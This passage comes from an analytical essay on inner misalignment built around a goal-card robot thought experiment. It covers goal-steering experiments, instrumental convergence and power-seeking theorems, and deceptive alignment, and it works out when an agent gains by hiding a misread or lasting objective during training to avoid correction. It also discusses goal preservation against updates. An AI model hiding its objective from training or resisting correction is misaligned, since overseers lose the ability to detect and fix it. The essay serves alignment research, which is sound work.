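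Networks can also encode several targets in the same channels. In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. When a small network trained on this game is put in a maze without locks, it still goes to the blue key first about 93% of the time, although it could go straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of its layers makes it go to the green key instead in 94% of trials. This seems to work because strongly negative activations mark the places the network has yet to visit and fade as it collects keys. Raising all the activations therefore makes them resemble those from later in the game, when it already has the blue key. The order of the keys is stored in the weights, but the network determines its progress from the scene.

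### When a swap moves something other than the goal

Finding a goal in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. *STAGE* (2026) includes a preliminary test on the robot model OpenVLA, in which the target could be read from one layer's activations. Replacing these activations with ones for a different target had little effect on the model's actions, and moved them closer to those for the new target in only 37 of 100 examples. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues could decode much of the grid from a single layer of their language model, but had to swap activations in all layers at once to change its moves.

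Swapping in activations from another task may change behaviour by transferring a movement instead of a goal. Grant and colleagues recorded activations while the robot model π0.5 did one task and inserted them while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. The model reproduced the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, but it moved to the old coordinates, wherever the objects now were. In a test on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm still grasped and released at the recorded position, picking up the wrong block if one was there and closing on nothing if not.

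A good swap therefore needs a second scene in which the same goal requires different actions. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, achieved this with programming languages. They gave a language model a list of small coding tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They then looked for attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose outputs carried the task from one program to another in a different language. They found 122 such heads. Inserting these heads' outputs from a Python program into a C++ one made the model start the Python program's task in up to 96% of cases, but in correct C++. They could also often get the model to describe the upcoming task in words several tokens before it began writing the code. (Another language model judged the results and counted partial matches as successes,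 so these figures may be generous.)

The model encoded the task redundantly. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still mostly do it, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. An experimenter who had swapped only the first 122 might have mistaken the model's remaining tendency to do the original task for evidence of a stored goal.

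They also found that the model keeps the encoding active while it writes the code, even though its architecture gives it few opportunities to carry information from one token to the next. Their explanation is that the model repeatedly rereads the goal from the prompt, compares it with the code so far, and does what remains. In support of this, when they changed what the heads read from the task description halfway through a task, the model switched to a different task. In these experiments, the goal stays in the input and the weights contain the procedure for reading it.

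This method would easily miss a stored goal, because Sen Sharma and colleagues chose the heads for their ability to carry tasks named in the prompt. But they report that the same heads' outputs can be used to describe a misaligned model's intentions in words. One could next remove the task list from the prompt, as the experimenter did with the blank card, and test whether the heads still encode a definite goal and whether inserting their outputs elsewhere makes the model pursue it.

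## Does the case for inner misalignment need a goal that no input supplies?

Suppose the experimenter tests the robot and finds that it stands still when the card is blank, drives past keys that open nothing, and goes to the orange object when the card names orange. As far as she can tell, it has no stored goal. This should reassure her only if the argument for inner misalignment requires a stored goal.

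Hubinger and colleagues worry that a trained model may search for plans although nobody intended it to, and that it may choose among them by the wrong criterion. People who think this could end in catastrophe usually add that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid interference, and that an agent that understands its training may hide its objective until training is over.

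### A strong search and a card

Unintended search is worrying because an optimizer may take extreme actions that nobody had in mind. Suppose the red object is in a glass cabinet. The robot with the lookup table would get stuck, as it did at the wall, but the robot that simulates routes may find that the shortest one goes through the glass. It would break the glass while searching for a way to reach the goal on the card, so this step of the case doesn't need a stored goal.

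It doesn't even need a mismatch with the base objective, since the reward $R$ ignores broken glass. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that it might be better to prevent mesa-optimizers from arising at all if the base objective is an imperfect measure of what people want.

An example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell has the same structure. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that capable systems would take a request so literally. He gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider infecting everybody. It refused and mentioned the harm this would cause.

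A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with a laboratory. But if the answer is sincere, the model has a concern for people's lives that the request didn't mention, which is a stored goal in the sense used here. At this step, the danger comes from an agent that has *only* the goal in its input.

### A wrong reading is enough for a mismatch

The card robot's base objective already includes the card. If the card names red, reaching red is correct by definition, so any mismatch between $S$ and $R$ must come from something the robot learned. That could be a stored goal, but it could also be a wrong rule for reading the card.

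Hubinger and colleagues describe several cleaning robots whose objectives match the base objective only in training. One robot's objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, so it cleans floors until it discovers the soil in a potted plant. Another's is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, so it scatters the dust and starts again. A third has the objective of minimizing the amount of stuff that exists, and in its mistaken model of the world, cleaning destroys dirt. It stops being useful once it learns where the dirt goes.

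These robots have stored goals, but a card robot could make each of these mistakes by misreading its card:

- If a different tone sounds for each colour, the robot may take "red" to mean "make the red tone sound". It will drive to the red object until it finds a button that plays the tone.
- It may take "red" to mean "bump into the red object as often as possible". Every training episode ended at the first bump, so nobody noticed.
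- It may take "red" to mean "make the red object disappear". In training, the room was reset as soon as the robot touched the object, so touching it seemed to work. In a room that nobody resets, the robot would look for a more effective method.

A small network can also make approximation errors, such as putting the boundary between red and orange in slightly the wrong place. None of these cases requires the robot to pursue anything when its card is blank.

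A misreading may be easier to contain than a stored goal. If an experimenter knows that the robot misreads "red", she can stop using red cards, whereas a stored goal is active whichever card she shows it. Avoiding red cards helps less if one faulty rule affects every colour, or if she discovers the misreading too late.

The size of the mismatch also matters. Thorstad points out that a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is already misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care enough about something else to outweigh that concern. He argues that broad training makes such large errors less likely, and that the known examples of goal misgeneralization involve much smaller ones. Many of these examples involve very simple agents, like the one that collected useless keys, and any current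 language model can explain why that is a mistake.

But being able to explain a mistake doesn't prevent it. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested also picked up keys that opened nothing, though less often. Thorstad is right that this is harmless. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was far more serious, but investigators haven't established what goal was behind it, so it isn't yet a clear counterexample.

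### Fetching coffee

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates it with Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Fetching coffee is the sort of goal that people give an agent as an input, so if the argument works at all, it works for goals supplied that way.

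*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical version. In its example, Pac-Man can either be killed by a ghost right away or stay alive and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and death is best in only two of them. In the other four, Pac-Man should avoid the ghost.

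Turner and Tadepalli then drop the assumption that the agent maximizes utility. Let $\theta$ be any setting that influences its decisions, and let $f(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that it brings about an outcome in the set $X$. Suppose that for every setting that favours $A$ over $B$, we can find $n$ rearranged settings that favour $B$, and that no two settings share a partner. They call such a decision-maker retargetable, and they prove that within each family of rearranged settings,

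$$\#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\ \ge\ n \cdot \#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') < f(A \mid \theta')\}.$$

The proof is a count: each setting that favours $A$ comes with $n$ settings of its own that favour $B$.

Now let the setting be a card. Suppose the robot can end up switched off or at one of the three objects, and there is a card for each outcome. If the robot follows its cards perfectly, one card leads to being switched off and the other three lead to staying on. So $A$ is "off", $B$ is "red, blue or green", and $n$ is 3. The robot stays on under most cards because three of the four name an outcome that requires it to be on.

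This count doesn't depend on whether the agent stores a goal or runs a search. The robot with the lookup table also satisfies the condition, provided its table covers the "off" card. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include an agent that picks an outcome at random. An agent that chooses death whatever its setting does not satisfy the condition.

However, Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process. The setting they vary is the reward function, and they speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent. The theorem covers any function of a setting, so it also applies to a card that somebody fills in after training. But in that case the theorem is about one trained robot given many different cards, whereas Turner and Tadepalli wanted to describe many agents trained on different reward functions.

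They also argue that the tendency grows with skill. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room with a key, and there is a sword some rooms away. An algorithm that can explore those rooms will train an agent to leave if the sword is worth more than the key, so if an agent stays in the first room, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. An older algorithm, DQN, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for these items would have made its agent leave.

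"Most settings" in the theorem counts every rearranged setting once, even if nobody would ever use it, so it doesn't mean "most likely". The theorem remains true even if people give the robot the "off" card nine times out of ten and it usually switches itself off. Turner and Tadepalli also say their results don't prove that anybody will build misaligned agents that seek power.

### From keeping options open to taking control

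In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that, for any two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. When it has more than two options or faces a sequence of decisions, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later.

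The bias towards more choices is close to what Turner and Tadepalli found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to seeking power or even survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is likely to play, even though this may kill it.

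He also warns against inferring "likely" from "more likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still unlikely to pick it. An advantage may also not be worth what it takes to get. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would just delay the milk. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow noted that plans for gaining power are favoured because there are more of them but disfavoured because their results are less predictable, and said he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

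Part of this criticism is weaker when applied to a card robot. Gallow objects that earlier proofs, including one from 2021 that Turner and Tadepalli generalize, describe outcomes too coarsely. A real agent might also care how it reaches an outcome, and might, for instance, prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. But a robot that only follows its card does have coarse preferences, because it cares only about which object it reaches.

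The milk example is harder to answer because it resembles the goals people give to machines. When we write the robot's card ourselves, we can ask whether that particular goal is easier to achieve with more power, so we don't need a theorem about random goals to predict what the robot will do. Treating goals as random makes more sense when millions of people write the cards and the developer can't foresee their requests, though even then these won't be spread evenly over everything imaginable.

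Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis. He works with decision trees and assumes only that the agent maximizes expected utility, whatever it values. Power is a convergent goal in this setting, but we often can't use it to rank an agent's options. For example, if one room contains a red and a green object and another contains a red and a blue one, we can't tell which gives the robot more power unless we know what it wants. A room with all three objects is at least as good as either, whichever card the robot gets. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

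Even this doesn't show that catastrophe would follow. Thorstad distinguishes between the claims that power would help most agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

This reply depends on the agent having other values. A robot whose only goal is the one on its card has no equivalent of Thorstad's scruples. The size of its task limits it instead. Suppose the robot would need ten minutes to gain control of all the doors in the building, and that this would save it two minutes on every card. In a single episode, it would lose eight minutes. If it cares about all its episodes, it will be ahead from the sixth onwards. So whether a card-following robot has reason to take over the doors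 depends more on how long its goal lasts than on where the goal comes from.

### Three visits or one

How long a goal lasts is also central to deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it:

- The agent has an objective that extends across parameter updates, so that it cares about what happens after training has changed its weights. (More generally, it must be able to achieve more by showing its objective later than by showing it now.)
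- It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training will end or because of something it does.

An agent has no reason to give up anything in this episode if it doesn't care about later ones, or if it doesn't know that selection links this episode to them. And if the threat never ends, the agent has no better time to wait for. This depends on what the agent expects, so a mistaken belief that training is over could also lead it to act.

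The paper's example is a three-by-three grid where a robot starts at the bottom left. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The robot's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the robot only after the first two. If the robot goes to B during training, the update gives it the base objective, and it goes to A from then on.

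If the robot knows all this, it does better by hiding its preference during training. If it goes to B in the first episode, it visits B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B in the last three episodes, it visits B three times.

The numbers depend on how strongly training reacts. Suppose a visit to B leads to a complete correction only with probability $r$, and otherwise changes nothing. A robot that goes to B every time then expects

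$$1 + (1-r) + 3(1-r)^2$$

visits, which is less than three only if $r$ is above one third. With $D$ episodes after training instead of three, the threshold is $1/D$. Current learning methods make only a small change after each mistake, which might seem to make hiding less worthwhile. But if the robot expects a thousand episodes after training, even a chance of 1 in 500 that a visit will change its objective is enough.

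The robot doesn't need to know when training ends, either. Suppose it can't tell which of the five episodes it is in and goes to B with probability $p$ each time. The expected number of visits is

$$5p - 7p^2 + 3p^3,$$

which is highest at $p = 5/9$, or about 0.56. (Hubinger and colleagues give about 0.61.) This yields 1.13 visits on average, compared with 1 for always going to B, so gambling is slightly better than being open.

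### The grid with a card

The robot in the grid has a stored goal of reaching B. We can test whether the case for inner misalignment needs such a goal by putting a red object in corner A and a red rug in corner B, then giving the robot a red card in all five episodes. The experimenter wants it to go to the object. One robot reads the card correctly, and another takes "red" to mean the rug. Each robot might care only about the current episode, or about following its own reading of the card in all five. The payoffs in the table count successes by the robot's own reading.

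| | Cares about this episode only | Cares about all five episodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads the card rightly** | Goes to the object and gets 1. It has nothing to hide. | Goes to the object every time and gets 5. It has nothing to hide. |
| **Misreads the card** | Gets 1 by going to the rug and 0 by going to the object, so it shows its mistake. | Gets 1 in total by showing its mistake and 3 by hiding it, so it hides. |

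Only the robot that misreads its card and cares about all five episodes gains by hiding. It would have no goal if the card were blank, so deception doesn't require a stored goal like reaching B, but it does require an objective that differs from the base objective and outlasts the update. The misreading makes the robot's objective differ, and concern for later episodes makes it last.

The table also shows what training can detect. The robot that misreads its card and cares only about today goes to the rug, and training corrects it. The other three robots go to the object in both training episodes and earn the same score. If training stops there, it can't distinguish the robot that hides from the two that read the card correctly.

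A goal input may help an agent meet the condition about knowing the base objective. The card contains the part of the base objective that changes from episode to episode, and an agent that has seen many cards could infer what kinds of tasks its trainers reward. It would still have to work out that failure leads to changes in its weights. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn this from its data, for example if a system that forecasts technology stocks reads about current AI methods.

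One assumption in the grid is that a robot with a lasting objective will act to preserve it. Gallow's results give this some support. Suppose an agent can choose between two prizes with its present desires, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three.

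Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, we can't predict from the robot's rationality alone that it will hide. But the robot in the grid hides because it adds up visits over five episodes and picks the plan with the highest total. Training could produce an agent that plans like this whether or not rationality requires it.

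### Cards that look ahead

In the table, the robot's concern for later episodes comes from its weights, but a card can also supply it. Suppose there is one episode a day, and training can change the robot only after the first two. Monday's card tells the robot to reach the red object as often as possible from Monday to Friday, and the cards for the other days tell it to reach the blue one. The experimenter wants each new card to replace the last, but the robot remembers Monday's card and gives it priority.

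On Tuesday, the robot has to choose. If it goes to red, training corrects it, and it ends the week with two visits to red. If it goes to blue on Tuesday and returns to red on Wednesday, it gets four. It has understood the words on every card, and the goal it hides came from an input. The weights supply only the rule that an older card outranks a newer one, which training was meant to prevent. (The robot also needs a memory that lasts from one day to the next, which ordinary card robots don't have.)

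The robot can also have a pointer objective that covers future cards, so that it wants to satisfy as many as possible. If it reads the cards correctly and the experimenter scores it correctly, it has nothing to hide from the experimenter, though like agent B it may want to influence which cards it gets. But suppose a clerical error makes training reward the robot for going to the green object on red cards. The robot can preserve its correct reading by going to the green object on those cards until training ends. It would then be deceptively aligned with respect to the base objective, although it is faithful to what the experimenter wrote.

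These cases show that deception requires an agent to care about something that an update would put at risk, and to pursue it in a way that differs from what training rewards. An input can provide this lasting goal, even to an agent that has no such goals when its input is blank. But no input provides the rule for using inputs, so a fault in that rule has to come from training.

### Does training produce goals that last?

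Ordinary goal-conditioned training doesn't reward a robot for caring about later episodes, because the room is reset after each episode and the robot's actions don't affect later ones. Hubinger and colleagues think such concern is most plausible when the training task calls for it, for example because actions have permanent consequences. But ordinary training doesn't discourage it either, since the two robots in the table that read the card correctly earn the same score.

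Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses two ways a goal might extend beyond the episode. First, the goal may never acquire a time limit. "Reach red objects" has no date in it, and a robot that learns this goal may apply it to next week once it can think about next week. Second, training may produce a lasting goal because such a goal raises the agent's score. An agent that understands its training and wants to keep a lasting goal intact will try to score well.

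The bottom row of the table shows how the latter could happen. A robot that misreads its card and cares only about today fails in training. Training could improve its score by correcting its reading or, if the robot understands its situation, by making it care about all its episodes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn to model the base objective faster than training can adjust its own objective. Once the agent successfully hides its objective, that objective has little effect on what it does in training, so there is little pressure to change it. But looking for the right moment to stop hiding takes computation, so any pressure for speed favours a robot that reads its card correctly. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how much extra computation this would take.

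Part of the case for expecting deception is a counting argument. Many lasting goals would lead an agent to score well in training for the sake of something else, while few goals match the base objective, so an agent that scores well probably has one of those other goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a robot faces twelve situations with three possible moves in each, and trains on ten of them. There are nine ways to choose moves for the other two, and only one gets both right. Counting would give the robot a one-in-nine chance of choosing it, but trained networks often do much better than that kind of count would predict.

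Belrose and Pope also rejected the assumption behind the argument that a network has a "goal slot", which training fills with one of the goals that would produce good behaviour. In their view, describing a network's goals is a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. If there is no slot, training does not pick a goal from a pool, and we can infer nothing from the pool's size. Gallow raises a related doubt, although he sets it aside. An agent trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want.

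One reply is that a better count would give more weight to goals that a learning algorithm finds easily. Hubinger and colleagues make this kind of argument from description length. They expect several misaligned objectives to be simpler than any that match the base objective everywhere. Whether that is true of a particular network is an empirical question, but success on new examples doesn't refute it, because a robot that hides its misreading of the card also does well in new training rooms. To tell that robot apart from one that reads the card correctly, we would need situations in which the robot hiding its misreading no longer expects to be corrected.

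Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which doesn't assign each goal an equal chance. He argues that because there seem to be many ways to end up with a scheming model, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reject this version too, because they deny that the number of ways is evidence. They and Carlsmith disagree about what we should believe before we know much about how training selects goals.

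An argument that AI is dangerous also doesn't have to assume that the AI has a separate slot for its goal. Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, says that people have misread him as assuming this. He expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of loosely connected parts without such a slot, and he thinks most of the difficulty is in making such a mind pursue any chosen objective. What it does would depend on how it resolves its internal conflicts over time. He does expect a superintelligence to settle on a particular objective eventually, at least judging by its behaviour, but by then it wouldn't let people change it.

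Soares therefore agrees with Belrose and Pope that training doesn't fill a tidy goal slot, but he doesn't think this removes the danger. His argument depends on a messy mind becoming more unified as it becomes more capable. One objection is that people are intelligent and still haven't settled what they want. Soares's view could still hold if a mind ended up with a stable compromise between several goals, as long as the mind protected that compromise from outside correction.

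On this view, the card is a poor guide to what a very capable robot would ultimately do. People can write a goal on the card, but the robot may have no corresponding internal part through which that goal takes control. If the robot later had to reconcile its habits with its cards, we couldn't tell from its training record which would prevail.
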